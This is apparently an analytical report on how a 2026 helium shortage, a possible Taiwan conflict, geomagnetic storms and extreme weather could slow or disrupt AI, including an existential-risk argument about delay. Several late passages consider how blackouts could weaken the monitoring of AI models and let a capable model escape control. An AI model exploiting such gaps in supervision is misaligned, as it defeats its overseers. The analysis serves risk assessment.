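The war began on 28 February, and within days Iran declared the Strait of Hormuz closed. Tankers carrying Qatar's liquefied natural gas (LNG) have no other route to the ocean. In Scientific American's *The AI boom is dangerously dependent on helium*, the consultant Phil Kornbluth explains that two of Qatar's three helium plants take their helium from the waste gas of LNG plants, which have to shut down once their storage tanks are full. The closure would therefore have stopped much of Qatar's helium production even without missile strikes.

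Iran also attacked the Ras Laffan complex on 2 March, according to The National's *Iran war puts endangered helium supplies at risk as Qatar halts exports* (2026). Axios' *Iran war deflates critical helium production supplies* (2026) reports that the state company QatarEnergy then stopped making LNG and "associated products". The damage matters mainly because repairs will take years. Ships can use a strait again soon after it reopens, but Qatar's energy minister expects the damaged LNG production lines to restart only by mid-2029, which is still ahead of schedule, according to Cabral's *QatarEnergy's damaged facilities to be back online ahead of schedule* (2026). Some exports have resumed, and gCaptain's *Qatar LNG Loadings Pick Up to Around Half of Pre-War Levels* (2026) puts LNG loadings in early November at around half their pre-war level, although LNG shipments are only a rough guide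 to helium.

*Helium shortage threatens semiconductor industry* (Aris, 2026) reports that Qatar produced 63 million cubic metres of helium in 2025, a third of world output, so the shutdown removed about 5.2 million cubic metres a month. The shortage was smaller than the lost supply because producers had been making more helium than customers wanted. Kornbluth subtracted a surplus of about 15% from a loss of about 30% and estimated a net shortage of around 15%.

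Kornbluth also told The National that other sources could replace only about half of the lost helium. A new Russian plant could supply 600 to 700 million cubic feet and a German storage site about 300 million, which together equal 40% to 45% of Qatar's annual output of about 2.2 billion cubic feet. Storage caverns in the United States could add some more. But St. John reports that Russia restricted helium exports in April to protect its own supply. The 15% figure is an early estimate that assumed fairly open trade, so the real shortage may have been larger at times.

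Transport made the shortage worse. Suppliers ship most helium as a very cold liquid in about 2,000 special containers, and the war trapped many of these in Qatar or at sea. Kornbluth expected the disruption to last at least two months after the strait reopened. Liquid helium slowly boils, and *Helium Supply Shock and Semiconductor Volatility* (Kara, 2026) reports that by late May some of the stranded containers had vented their gas before reaching Asia.

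Helium prices had doubled by mid-March. In June Nippon Sanso, Japan's largest industrial gas supplier, announced a further average rise of more than 30% (DIGITIMES, *China moves to build helium reserve*, 2026). Chipmakers could easily afford this, because helium makes up less than 1% of the cost of a processed wafer, the silicon disc on which they make chips.

Running out of helium would be much more serious. A chip factory may etch a wafer hundreds of times, blowing helium against the back of the wafer to keep its temperature steady. Neon could do the same job but might cost 10,000 times as much, a physicist told Marketplace.

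### Did the shortage stop the AI build-out?

Many of the early warnings were severe. In March, *Iran war cut off helium from Qatar* (Chan, 2026) warned that shortages would start to be felt within weeks and threaten the chip supply behind the AI boom. heise's *Blocked Strait of Hormuz* relayed a warning that TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix, three of the most important chipmakers, could struggle to keep production running. *Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan Warned Helium Could Choke AI Chips in June* (Zafar, 2026) reported that Intel's chief executive called helium an overlooked bottleneck for AI chips that month.

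Kara's forecast is the easiest to check because it has a deadline. Kara wrote that East Asian chip factories had almost used up their 60 to 90 days of emergency helium stocks by late May, and that within another 90 days they would have to ration helium and give priority to their most profitable AI products. In April, Oxford Economics' *Chip sector has enough helium, for now* (2026) had predicted no severe disruption to chip production and a continued AI investment boom.

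If chipmakers had cut production sharply, they would probably have bought fewer blank wafers. The trade association SEMI (2026) publishes the area of silicon that suppliers ship each quarter, and Evertiq's *Silicon wafer shipments increase 13.4% in Q3 as AI demand broadens* (2026) gives SEMI's latest figures.

| Quarter | 2025, million square inches | 2026, million square inches | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
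| January–March | 2,896 | 3,275 | +13.1% |
| April–June | 3,327 | 3,573 | +7.4% |
| July–September | 3,313 | 3,756 | +13.4% |

Growth slowed in the second quarter, but SEMI's shipment figure was still 9.1% above the first quarter's. Shipments then rose again in the months when Kara expected rationing. Chipmakers are unlikely to have spent half a year stockpiling wafers they lacked the helium to process while also buying more machines. Their equipment spending in the third quarter was 45% higher than a year earlier, according to SEMI.

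Sales figures are weaker evidence, because a shortage can raise revenue by raising prices. *Global chip sales top US$500 billion in a single quarter* (Chen, 2026) reports that chip sales reached $517.7 billion in the third quarter, 24.1% more than in the second. Wafer shipments grew by only 5.1% over the same period, so most of the increase came from higher prices or more valuable chips. Two BlackRock fund managers quoted in Axios' *Supply chain cracks constrain AI boom* blamed rising chip prices more on demand than on supply problems.

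The predicted cascade did not happen. There was some rationing, as when one of the three helium suppliers to Polar Semiconductor, an American chipmaker, restricted its deliveries. Chip output might have grown faster with plenty of helium, but the shortage did not stop the AI build-out. Oxford Economics' forecast has so far been much more accurate than Kara's.

The main reason is probably that chipmakers could get helium that would otherwise have gone to other users. Suppliers give chip factories and hospitals priority in a shortage, while sellers of party balloons may get nothing. Many factories had also kept larger stocks since the supply problems of the COVID-19 pandemic. It is less clear whether recycling helped. Oxford Economics counted it among the industry's strengths, but a materials consultant told Scientific American that chip factories were not recycling their helium.

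Asian chipmakers also changed suppliers. By July the United States had become the leading source of helium and similar gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). The switch solved their supply problem but created a milder version of it, dependence on the new supplier, which Wang (2026) warns about in *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk*. The US government sold its helium reserve in 2024, so it has less to fall back on if American production fails.

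This is a single case, and the war happened to come during a surplus. Without that surplus, the same strikes would have caused a net shortage of about 30% instead of 15%. Even so, the episode is a good reason to distrust forecasts that trace one missing input through a supply chain and assume that nobody will work around it.

### Taiwan and the loss of funding

Chipmakers can outbid other buyers for scarce helium, but there are no spare advanced chip factories for them to buy. In 2019 Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity to make the most advanced logic chips, the kind that perform calculations, and South Korea had the other 8%, according to *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era* (Varas et al., 2021), a study by Boston Consulting Group and the American chip industry's trade association. Taiwan's share has since fallen somewhat because TSMC now also makes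 advanced chips in Arizona, but most leading AI chips still depend on Taiwan.

Varas and colleagues estimated that a one-year halt at Taiwan's contract chipmakers would cost electronics companies about $490 billion in revenue, and that permanently replacing the factories would take at least three years and $350 billion. These figures now understate the money at stake, given that the world spent more than $500 billion on chips in a single quarter of 2026. In 2024, Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion, or 10% of world output, and that a blockade without an invasion would cost about half that. Both figures include lost trade and financial damage as well as lost chips.

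AI companies might lose a smaller share of their chips than the world as a whole, because they could outbid other buyers, as chipmakers did for helium. As an invented example, suppose that 20% of advanced chipmaking capacity lies outside Taiwan and that AI chips normally use 30% of the world total. If Taiwan's production stopped and AI companies bought everything that remained, they would still have two thirds of their usual supply, while phone makers would have none. Moving production to a different factory would be slow, though, because engineers have to adapt a chip's design to each factory's process.

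The chips already in data centres would also keep working. If 5% of them failed each year and nobody replaced them, 86% would still run after three years. Their owners could keep serving customers or shift some of that capacity to training. A war over Taiwan would therefore slow the growth of compute without removing the compute that trained today's models. Companies could probably use it to build somewhat more capable models, so the war would offer little protection if dangerous systems are only a small step away. It would offer more protection if those systems need many times the compute that exists now.

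A fall in investment could slow AI without any physical damage. On 5 November 2026 an index of chip company shares fell 12.25%, two days after the industry reported record sales, according to EconoTimes' *September Chip Sales Rise 146.8% Before Chip Index Falls 12.25%* (2026). The index lost a quarter of its value over October and November, as 24/7 Wall St. reports in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) reports that investors were worried about how companies would finance their AI spending and whether it would pay off. Lower share prices make it harder for companies to raise more money. A lasting loss of funding would hurt developers in a way the helium shortage did not, because they could no longer outbid other buyers. It would hurt developers that rely on outside investors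 most, and might leave AI development to a few rich companies. There is no sign yet that the fall in share prices has cut chip orders. On 1 December EconoTimes' *AI Memory Demand Lifts 2026 Global Semiconductor Sales Outlook to $1.8 Trillion* (2026) reported that industry forecasters had also raised their estimate of 2027 sales, from about $1.9 trillion to $2.6 trillion.

### The case for delay

Suppose a shock delayed the most advanced AI by a year. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 distinction between state risks and transition risks helps in judging whether that would reduce the total danger. A state risk accumulates for as long as the world stays in a vulnerable condition. For example, every year in which countries keep nuclear weapons adds another year's chance of nuclear war. People face a transition risk once, when a dangerous technology arrives, and waiting does not add to it.

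McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, treats superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than the best human minds, as a transition risk. The outcome in question is an existential catastrophe, which is human extinction or an equally permanent disaster. A delay gives researchers more time to make the AI safe, but it also leaves humanity exposed to other dangers that a safe superintelligence might have removed. If research lowers AI risk by *a* percentage points a year and the other dangers add *s* points a year, a delay of *d* years changes total risk by roughly

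*d* × (*s* − *a*).

Delay helps if *a* is larger than *s*. McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that research would take about 50 years to bring this chance close to zero. If progress is steady, *a* is about one percentage point per year. For *s*, McAleese uses estimates from Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*.

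| State risk | Chance of existential catastrophe per century | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001% |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001% |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural events | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001% |
| Total | about 1 in 310 | about 0.003% |

A year's delay therefore removes about 1 percentage point of AI risk and adds about 0.003 points of state risk, a ratio of roughly 300 to 1. Even if the guess about safety research is too optimistic by a factor of 100, delay would still reduce total risk.

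The comparison becomes much closer when it includes other dangerous technologies. Ord put the risk this century at 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for unforeseen human-caused dangers and 1 in 50 for other human-caused dangers. McAleese combines these into about 8%. Spread evenly over the century, that risk would add about 0.08 percentage points a year, and delay would still lower total risk as long as research removed more than about 0.09 points a year. But these are transition risks too, so they will probably not be spread evenly. If a one-year delay allowed engineered pandemics to become possible before a safe superintelligence could help prevent them, that year alone might add as much as 3 points.

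McAleese therefore concludes that delay would reduce total risk if state risks were the only other risks, but is uncertain whether it would once other new technologies are included. The calculation also leaves out disasters that humanity would survive. A nuclear war that killed a tenth of the world's people would be a global catastrophe, but it would barely count in a table of existential risks. Including such wars would require a higher figure for *s*.

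All the inputs are guesses, as McAleese says of the AI figures. Whatever their values, the whole benefit of delay in this calculation comes from *a*, the yearly progress of safety research.

### Why a chip shortage may waste the time

A chip shortage favours safety in some ways. McAleese worries about a "hardware overhang", in which chips become so cheap and plentiful that many small teams can build a superintelligence. These teams may be unable to afford safety staff, and regulators would find it harder to watch them all. A shortage limits the number of developers. Safety researchers could also use the delay to study existing models, and their results are more likely to apply to the first superintelligence if it resembles those models.

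One objection is that algorithms keep improving while chips are scarce. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, three years of better algorithms would have the same effect as about 23 times as many chips.

Suppose that the stock of chips normally doubles every year and that a war stops its growth for three years. With only algorithms improving, AI's effective compute would grow almost threefold a year instead of the usual almost sixfold. Those three years would bring as much progress as 1.8 ordinary years, a delay of only 1.2 years. If manufacturers then returned the stock of chips to its old trend within a year, effective compute would grow about 45-fold in that year. Safety researchers would have gained some time, but they would then face much faster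 progress than usual.

The objection is sound in principle but probably too strong in this form. Researchers test new algorithms by training models, so a chip shortage slows that work too. New chip factories also start up gradually. A jump is most likely if chips become available again much faster than they disappeared, for example if a blockade ends and the factories are intact.

Scarcity may also make countries less willing to cooperate. In July 2026 China temporarily banned helium exports. Hsiao (2026), in *China's temporary helium export ban*, interprets this as a sign that Beijing did not expect the shortage to end soon. Russia had already restricted its exports, and in October the United States classed helium as a critical material. These measures were mild, and none was aimed at a rival's AI. But governments value advanced chips far more than helium, and states that feared losing access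 to chips might compete harder and share less. This rivalry would be most intense during a war over Taiwan, which would also add pressure to drop safeguards.

Safety work might also lose out when compute is short. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. According to sources in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (Jeremy Kahn, Fortune, 2024), the team never received it, and the company turned down many of its requests for chips. OpenAI broke up the team in 2024. One company's record doesn't prove a general rule, but this happened during a boom. A developer that was losing money or falling behind would have even more reason to give its remaining chips to products that bring in revenue.

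McAleese's argument therefore supports a planned peacetime delay with well-funded safety research much more strongly than a delay caused by war. A shortage that mainly reduced the production of new chips, without cutting research budgets, could still lower the risk of loss of control. But if the shortage came with a war between the United States and China, I expect the damage to cooperation and oversight would outweigh the benefit of a year or two of delay.

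### AI risk after a collapse

A collapse of civilisation would cause the longest delay. Without power grids or chip factories, nobody could build advanced AI, and the risk of losing control of it would fall almost to zero for decades or longer. Whether the risk stayed low would depend on what the survivors rebuilt.

Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra (2013) studied a similar problem in *Double catastrophe*. They considered cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles, the standard example of a latent risk. If a war or a pandemic ended the spraying, the warming would return and hit survivors who were already struggling. Humanity might survive either disaster alone, but Baum and colleagues consider extinction a plausible worst case for the two together.

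AI fits this pattern only in part. Services that ran on AI would stop just when survivors needed them, which would make the first disaster worse. But an AI system acting against human wishes would be a less likely second disaster, because it needs electricity and repairs that a collapsed society could not supply. The danger from the particles comes back when maintenance stops, whereas the immediate danger from such a system would end, and could return only after people had rebuilt the technology.

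A society rebuilt after a collapse might handle AI better than ours. It might remember the collapse as a warning, or develop slowly enough for safety research to keep up. But it might equally be poorer, more divided and more desperate, and McAleese argues that people in such a world would be more willing to gamble on risky technology. Some published algorithms and trained models would probably survive because many copies exist, while the laboratories and regulators able to test them would be gone. Once chips became available again, AI could advance faster than it did the first time.

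Even if the second attempt went better, the collapse would have to be almost certain to end in recovery before it reduced total risk. Let *r* be the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI without a collapse, *q* the chance that civilisation recovers and *r*′ the AI risk in the rebuilt society. The collapse lowers the total only if

(1 − *q*) + *q* × *r*′ < *r*.

Suppose that recovery is 90% likely. If AI risk would otherwise have been 10%, a rebuilt society that made AI perfectly safe would only break even, because the 10% chance of never recovering is as large as the AI risk avoided. If AI risk would otherwise have been 50%, the rebuilt society would have to bring it below about 44% to come out ahead. That is easier to imagine, but the calculation leaves out the billions of people who might die in the collapse.

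## A severe geomagnetic storm

A geomagnetic storm is a disturbance of Earth's magnetic field that follows an eruption on the Sun. It can black out a power grid. In the most pessimistic forecasts, the blackout lasts for years, which would come close to the collapse of civilisation discussed above. The regulator of North America's grid expects one to last hours or days. A data centre with full fuel tanks can run without the grid for a day but not for a year, so a storm's effect on AI depends heavily on which forecast is right.

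### From the Sun to the transformer

The worst storms come from coronal mass ejections, clouds of charged particles and magnetic field that weigh billions of tonnes. Most miss Earth. One that hits arrives 14 to 96 hours after leaving the Sun, according to the *2012 Special Reliability Assessment* (2012) by NERC, the North American grid regulator. *The Economic Impact of Critical National Infrastructure Failure Due to Space Weather* (Oughton, 2021) explains that if the cloud's magnetic field points south, opposite to Earth's, the two fields partly cancel and much more of the cloud's energy gets through Earth's field.

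That energy drives currents of millions of amperes through the upper atmosphere. As these currents fluctuate, they change the magnetic field at ground level, and this change creates an electric field in the ground. The electric field's strength depends on how fast the magnetic field changes and on the type of rock, according to the US Geological Survey fact sheet *The Solar Cycle, Geology, and Geoelectric Hazards for Power Grids* (2024). The electric field stays weak in wet sedimentary rock, which conducts electricity well, but some storms produce more than 10 volts per kilometre in dry igneous or metamorphic rock, which conducts poorly.

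A power line across such rock is an easier path for the current than the ground. If the field is 5 volts per kilometre and the line is 200 kilometres long, the voltage along the line is 5 × 200 = 1,000 volts. If the line, the transformers at its ends and their earth connections have a total resistance of 5 ohms, the current is 1,000 ÷ 5 = 200 amperes. Engineers call this a geomagnetically induced current.

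A large power line can easily carry another 200 amperes, but the induced current is a problem because it hardly alternates. Ordinary grid current completes 50 or 60 cycles a second, while an induced current takes between ten seconds and a few hours to complete one, so it affects a transformer almost like direct current. A transformer passes power from one winding to another through a magnetic field in an iron core. The induced current pushes that field in one direction, and for half of each cycle of the grid current the core cannot hold any more magnetism, which is called half-cycle saturation.

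A saturated core leaks magnetic field into nearby metal parts, which heat up and can damage the transformer's insulation. It also distorts the alternating current with harmonics, which are currents at multiples of the normal frequency, and draws far more reactive power, the power that moves back and forth in the grid and maintains the voltage. Harmonics can cause protective relays to wrongly disconnect the equipment that supplies reactive power. The voltage then falls, more equipment disconnects, and the grid may collapse within minutes.

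A storm can cause a blackout by destroying transformers or by making the voltage collapse, and which one happens affects how long the blackout lasts. In the example above, the 200 amperes would split between the line's three conductors, about 67 amperes each. American rules require owners to check a transformer for overheating if it might receive 75 amperes per conductor. *A State-Level Assessment of Space Weather Impact on the Virginia Power Grid* (Verma, Bor and colleagues, 2026) stresses that 75 amperes is the threshold for an assessment, and that a transformer will not necessarily fail there.

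### What past storms did

The most famous storm struck in September 1859, about 17 hours after the astronomer Richard Carrington saw a bright flare on the Sun. It started fires in telegraph stations around the world, and some lines kept working on induced current after operators disconnected the power supply. There were no power grids yet, so the Carrington storm is good evidence of how strong a geomagnetic storm can be but little evidence of how one would affect transformers.

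In March 1989 a weaker storm brought down Quebec's grid in about 90 seconds and left more than six million people without electricity. NERC attributes much of the collapse to relays that disconnected sources of reactive power. Operators had restored 83% of the power after nine hours, according to *Geomagnetic Storms* (2015), a review by the American charity evaluator GiveWell. The storm also damaged two major transformers in Quebec and one at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey. Salem stayed shut for six weeks, and Oughton notes that it might have closed for up to a year without a spare transformer.

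The storm of May 2024 was the strongest in about 20 years. *Major Space Weather Risks Identified via Coupled Physics-Engineering-Economic Modeling* (Oughton, Bor and colleagues, 2024) places it between a 50-year and a 100-year storm. *Brace for Impact* (LaNeve, Oughton and colleagues, 2025) reports on a survey and interviews about the storm with operators of grids, satellites and aircraft. No grid operator reported replacing any equipment, but one said that without a planned sequence of line switching, the peak current would have passed 200 amperes and might have caused damage. Only 18% of the organisations contacted took part, so the study may have missed some problems.

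Data centres also fared well. Davis (2024), in *Why didn't data center operators notice the 2024 solar storms?*, interviewed operators for the Uptime Institute, an industry body, and found no disruption. Davis credits grid operators' preparations, backup power and luck, but estimates that the Carrington storm was two to four times as intense as the 2024 storms.

### How bad another Carrington storm would be

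In the most alarming forecast, the worst case of the American consultant John Kappenman, the United States loses more than 300 of its largest transformers. The country has about 2,000 of these, according to *GIC-Related Observations During the May 2024 Geomagnetic Storm in the United States* (2025), so it would lose about 15% of them. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, published a similar but milder forecast in 2013. Rivers, Gajewski and Denkenberger modelled much rarer storms in *Global transformer overheating from geomagnetic storms* (2024).

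| Source | Storm | People without power | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kappenman | 1 in 100 to 1 in 200 years | 130 million in the US | Years |
| Lloyd's | Carrington-scale | 20–40 million in North America | 16 days to 1–2 years |
| NERC | Severe | No estimate | Hours to days after a voltage collapse |
| Oughton and colleagues | 1 in 100 years | 4.1 million in the US | No estimate |
| Oughton and colleagues | 1 in 250 years | 5.7 million in the US | No estimate |
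| Rivers and colleagues | 1 in 10,000 years | About 1% of Europe and North America | Months to years |

The main disagreement is over how many transformers would burn out. NERC thinks a voltage collapse is far more likely than widespread burnout, and expects damage to be mostly limited to certain older designs and to transformers near the end of their lives. In 2011 the US government asked JASON, a group of independent scientists, to examine Kappenman's worst case. The group did not find it plausible, because it could not check Kappenman's proprietary data and algorithms, and because grids in Quebec and Finland had received large induced currents without catastrophic damage.

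David Roodman, who investigated the subject for GiveWell, found another problem with Kappenman's scenario. It takes a very high rate of magnetic change recorded in one Swedish town and applies it to a band spanning the United States, which is further south. Roodman thinks the figure may also be twice the true value. These are strong objections, and nobody seems to have answered them well.

The evidence that the hazard itself is serious is better. *Mapping a Carrington storm* (Love, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) combines records of 40 storms with ground measurements at 1,616 sites. The team estimates that a Carrington-class storm would produce electric fields above 5 volts per kilometre in many parts of the eastern and midwestern United States, and fields 55% stronger than in 1989. Within Virginia alone, fields would range from 0.05 to about 30 volts per kilometre. Love told USGS (2025) that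 such a storm could be far more hazardous than the power industry is prepared for. The agency's own worst case is days or weeks of disruption, much shorter than Kappenman's.

Oughton and colleagues call their figures a lower bound because they model only overheating and leave out voltage collapse. That is reasonable in principle, but the storm of May 2024 provides a test. Verma and colleagues applied a version of the same model to Virginia and estimated that this storm put 323,000 people in the state at risk of losing power, almost as many as in a 100-year storm. Davis found no evidence of any such blackout. Precautions by grid operators may explain some of the gap, but the model probably overstates how easily transformers overheat. Its estimates of the currents are also uncertain, since their correlation with measurements in Tennessee ranged from 0.02 to 0.70 across sites.

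Rivers and colleagues acknowledge similar weaknesses. They published their paper with a summary of the reviewers' objections, including that its predictions for particular regions could be wrong by orders of magnitude. They still doubt that corrections would make a storm a likely cause of a global food catastrophe.

On this evidence, another Carrington storm would most likely black out one or more large regions for hours or days, with longer outages in places that lost several transformers at once. A continent-wide blackout lasting years looks very unlikely, though no modern grid has been through a storm of that size.

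There is less dispute about how often such storms occur. Love calls them "100-year-type events", which is close to Kappenman's figure. A 1 in 100 chance each year means a 9.6% chance of at least one such storm in a decade, and a 1 in 200 chance means 4.9%. But the record is short. Oughton lists the storm of May 1921 as similar in size to Carrington's, and a storm in 1872 may have been comparable, since it produced auroras within about 20 degrees of the magnetic equator. In July 2012 the Sun released a very powerful ejection that missed Earth.

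### Replacement transformers and the AI boom

If a storm did destroy transformers, replacing them would take longer now than a decade ago. In 2014 the US Department of Energy put the wait at 5 to 16 months. Power Magazine reports that a survey by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie in the second quarter of 2025 found average waits of 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for the units that connect power stations to the grid. By May 2026 the wait for the largest units was up to four years, according to pv magazine (2026). Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* gives lower figures of over 12 months for most units and over 24 months for the largest.

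Data centres are part of the reason, because their developers compete with power companies to buy transformers. E&E News' *Data center surge is driving up transformer costs* describes American manufacturers as overwhelmed. The growth of AI could therefore lengthen a blackout even if no AI system malfunctions.

This effect may be smaller than the waiting times suggest. Kappenman told GiveWell that a factory normally needs about four months to assemble one transformer and can make 30 to 50 a year. Most of a two-year wait is therefore probably time in the queue, and after a disaster a government could move damaged substations to the front. Ten factories making nothing else could replace 300 transformers in a year. Kappenman replies that factories also need power, materials and transport, and that countries might restrict exports. Export restrictions are a real worry for the United States, which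 imports about 80% of its large transformers. But manufacturers are also building new factories to meet the demand that lengthened the queue, and in an emergency substations could use any transformers already delivered to data centre developers.

In that case the storm would hold back AI as well. Existing data centres might have power again within days, while new ones waited years for their transformers. As with a chip shortage, the delay would lower AI risk only if people used the time for safety work.

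### Keeping AI running through a blackout

The storm would not damage the servers directly, because it induces strong currents only in very long conductors. Data centres have backup batteries and diesel generators. Davis reports that most hold enough fuel for at least 12 hours at full load, and that more cautious operators store several days' worth. Many sites run well below full load, and at half load a 12-hour supply lasts about a day. Even 12 hours would have covered the nine-hour blackout in Quebec.

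After that, the data centre needs fuel deliveries. A diesel generator burns roughly a quarter of a litre for each kilowatt-hour it produces, so a data centre that uses 100 megawatts would burn about 25,000 litres an hour, or 600,000 litres a day, which is around 17 road tankers. Every hospital, water company and telephone network in the region would need diesel too, and Davis warns that there may not be enough tankers to supply them all. A government that had to ration fuel would struggle to justify giving much of it to AI training. Operators can make their fuel last longer by shutting down less important work, but Davis says this is not yet common.

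A severe storm could disrupt communications as well as power. Storms disturb the radio signals from navigation satellites, which many networks also use to synchronise their clocks. In 2003 a storm disabled an American satellite navigation service for aircraft for 30 hours. Undersea cables are a lesser worry. Their optical fibres do not carry induced current, although the line that powers the equipment along the cable can. A data centre with plenty of fuel might therefore still lose its connection to customers, especially if their own networks had no power.

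A blackout would interrupt AI but would not erase existing models. A model's weights, the numbers set during training, are stored in files that last without electricity, so a company could normally reload the same models once the power returned. By contrast, some customers permanently lost data when drones hit data centres in Bahrain and Russia.

A storm could still disable a data centre and its backup sites together, much as the drones did, because data centres on one grid can lose power at the same time. Distance alone is a poor guide to a backup site's safety. The enormous differences within Virginia suggest that a backup site is safer on a separate grid and on rock that conducts well, even if it is fairly close.

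### Service failure, misuse and loss of control

A long blackout makes AI service failures more likely, and more harmful wherever people have come to depend on AI. But it stops so many other things that the loss of AI may account for little of the damage. If a hospital has no power, losing its diagnostic software is a minor problem. The loss matters more if the hospital has a generator but the data centre that runs the software has run out of diesel.

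Restarting a dead grid, known as a black start, requires staff to bring power stations back in a careful order. In LaNeve and colleagues' study, 70% of participating grid operators had practised a black start or run similar simulations. If an operator came to rely on an AI tool for the job, and the tool ran in a data centre that needed the grid, the tool would be unavailable until the grid was restored. Running it on a computer with its own power supply would solve most of the problem.

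A severe storm could either reduce or increase AI misuse. Criminals in the affected area would lose power and network access, but attackers elsewhere would not. Those attackers could use public space weather forecasts to prepare a day ahead, and engineers who expected their equipment to behave strangely might mistake a cyberattack for an effect of the storm. This is an inference, and published accounts of past storms describe no such attack.

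A blackout lowers the risk of loss of control for as long as it keeps the computers off, but the risk could rise during an uneven recovery. Suppose an AI company runs a model in Texas, while the staff and servers that monitor it are in a part of Virginia that is still without power. The company would have to switch off a working service, perhaps one that hospitals were using in the emergency, or let it run with less supervision. Engineers rushing to restart systems might also skip security checks, as they might after a drone strike, or give AI agents wider permissions to speed up repairs. All of this is also inference, because no storm has yet put a modern AI company in that position.

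One simple precaution would be to have the model stop whenever it loses contact with its monitor. In Korkali and colleagues' simulations of the Polish grid, immediate shutdown after a lost link was the design that let failures spread. Immediate shutdown is still safer for an AI system that might be dangerous, although it means more service failures during a storm. A company could reduce those failures by keeping a second monitoring team in another region.

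A storm would probably affect the risk of losing control of an AI less than the risk of service failure. Supervision would be weak only briefly unless the blackout was very long, and this would matter only if the company already had a model capable of escaping control.

### Forecasts and protective shutdowns

AI could also reduce the damage by improving forecasts. In August 2025 IBM and NASA released Surya, an AI model trained on images of the Sun. They reported that it classified solar flares 16% more accurately than earlier methods and could predict a flare up to two hours ahead. A flare is a burst of radiation, while the ejection that threatens power grids takes at least 14 hours to arrive, so two more hours of notice would help protect grids only a little.

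Grid operators most need to know how strong the storm will be at their own substations. One told LaNeve and colleagues that even the highest official warning, G5, gives too little detail to decide what to do. A good forecast requires knowing the direction of the cloud's magnetic field, which forecasters generally cannot measure until the cloud reaches spacecraft about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth. A cloud travelling at 1,000 kilometres a second would cover the remaining distance in 25 minutes. At around 2,500 kilometres a second, the speed at which the July 2012 ejection left the Sun, it would take ten minutes. The fastest storms tend to be among the most dangerous, and they leave operators the least time to act on a reliable forecast.

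AI forecasting models also have very few extreme storms to learn from. *Empirical Relationship for Geomagnetically Induced Currents (GIC) and Solar Wind Conditions* (2026) relates the solar wind to the currents in a grid, and cautions that a model fitted only to the May 2024 storm should not be expected to work for others. Machine learning has the same problem, because a Carrington storm would be a severe distribution shift, meaning that conditions would be unlike the training data. High accuracy on ordinary storms would be weak evidence that a model could forecast an extreme one.

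With enough warning, operators can postpone maintenance, bring more reactive power online and switch lines to steer current away from vulnerable transformers. New Zealand's grid operator did this in May 2024, and measurements and models suggest that it reduced the induced currents. Operators can also disconnect a small part of the grid, blacking it out for a few hours to protect its transformers.

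Disconnecting the wrong part of the grid can make matters worse, because the current moves elsewhere. Verma and colleagues tested three search algorithms that chose which substations in Virginia to disconnect, using nine statistically generated storms and three real ones. The first algorithm's choice increased estimated losses in ten of the twelve storms. The second did very well in all nine generated storms but increased losses in all three real ones, by up to $400 million in the May 2024 storm. Only the third helped in every storm, at a cost of about $204,000 per use, but it had selected its substation using the same three real storms. An operator who let an AI system make this choice would want to test it on storms not used to develop it, and to keep a person able to overrule it in the minutes available.

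## Extreme weather and power grids that carry AI load

A geomagnetic storm strong enough to threaten the grid may come once in a century or two, but heatwaves, ice storms and lightning come every year. They can cut off a data centre's power or overwhelm its cooling. Data centres can also endanger the grid, because they use so much electricity and many disconnect at once. On 22 July 2026 a single power line failed in Virginia, and within two minutes data centres using about 3,800 megawatts had disconnected.

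### How weather disrupts data centres

Almost all the electricity that servers use ends up as heat, so a data centre can fail in hot weather even when its power supply is working. On 19 July 2022, the first day that temperatures in Britain passed 40°C, Google and Oracle had to shut down equipment in London because their cooling could not keep up. Google's incident report described several redundant cooling systems failing at once in the extreme heat. This was a common-cause failure, because the hot air that strained the main coolers also strained the spares, which protect against a broken part.

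Drought makes cooling harder because many data centres rely on evaporating water. Some can switch to dry coolers when water runs short, but these use more electricity, and the grid may have little to spare during a heatwave. Demand in the area of Dominion Energy, the main utility in northern Virginia, reached a record 25,192 megawatts on 3 July 2026, according to figures in Wharton (2026), *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*.

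Storms mostly harm data centres by cutting the power, which leaves them dependent on their generators. In 2012, Hurricane Sandy flooded a building in lower Manhattan and disabled the pumps that sent diesel up from the basement. Staff and customers of the hosting company Peer 1 carried fuel up 17 floors to keep the servers running.

### The Virginia event of July 2024

Backup power protects a data centre from a blackout but can cause problems for other grid users. At about 7 pm on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrestor, which protects equipment from voltage surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Virginia. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes what followed.

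Protective equipment disconnected the line within a few hundredths of a second, then automatically reconnected it. Utilities set up lines this way because many faults, such as a branch touching a wire, clear by themselves. This fault was permanent, so every attempt to reconnect caused another short circuit. Each time, the voltage nearby fell to 25–40% of normal.

| Voltage dip | Seconds after the first dip | Length in milliseconds | Cause |
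|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 | Arrestor fails |
| 2 | 0.5 | 66 | Both ends of the line reconnect |
| 3 | 15.9 | 58 | End A reconnects |
| 4 | 21.3 | 50 | End B reconnects |
| 5 | 76.2 | 66 | End A reconnects |
| 6 | 81.7 | 59 | End B reconnects |

About 1,500 megawatts of demand disappeared, all of it from data centres whose own equipment had moved them to backup power. The utility had not disconnected any of them.

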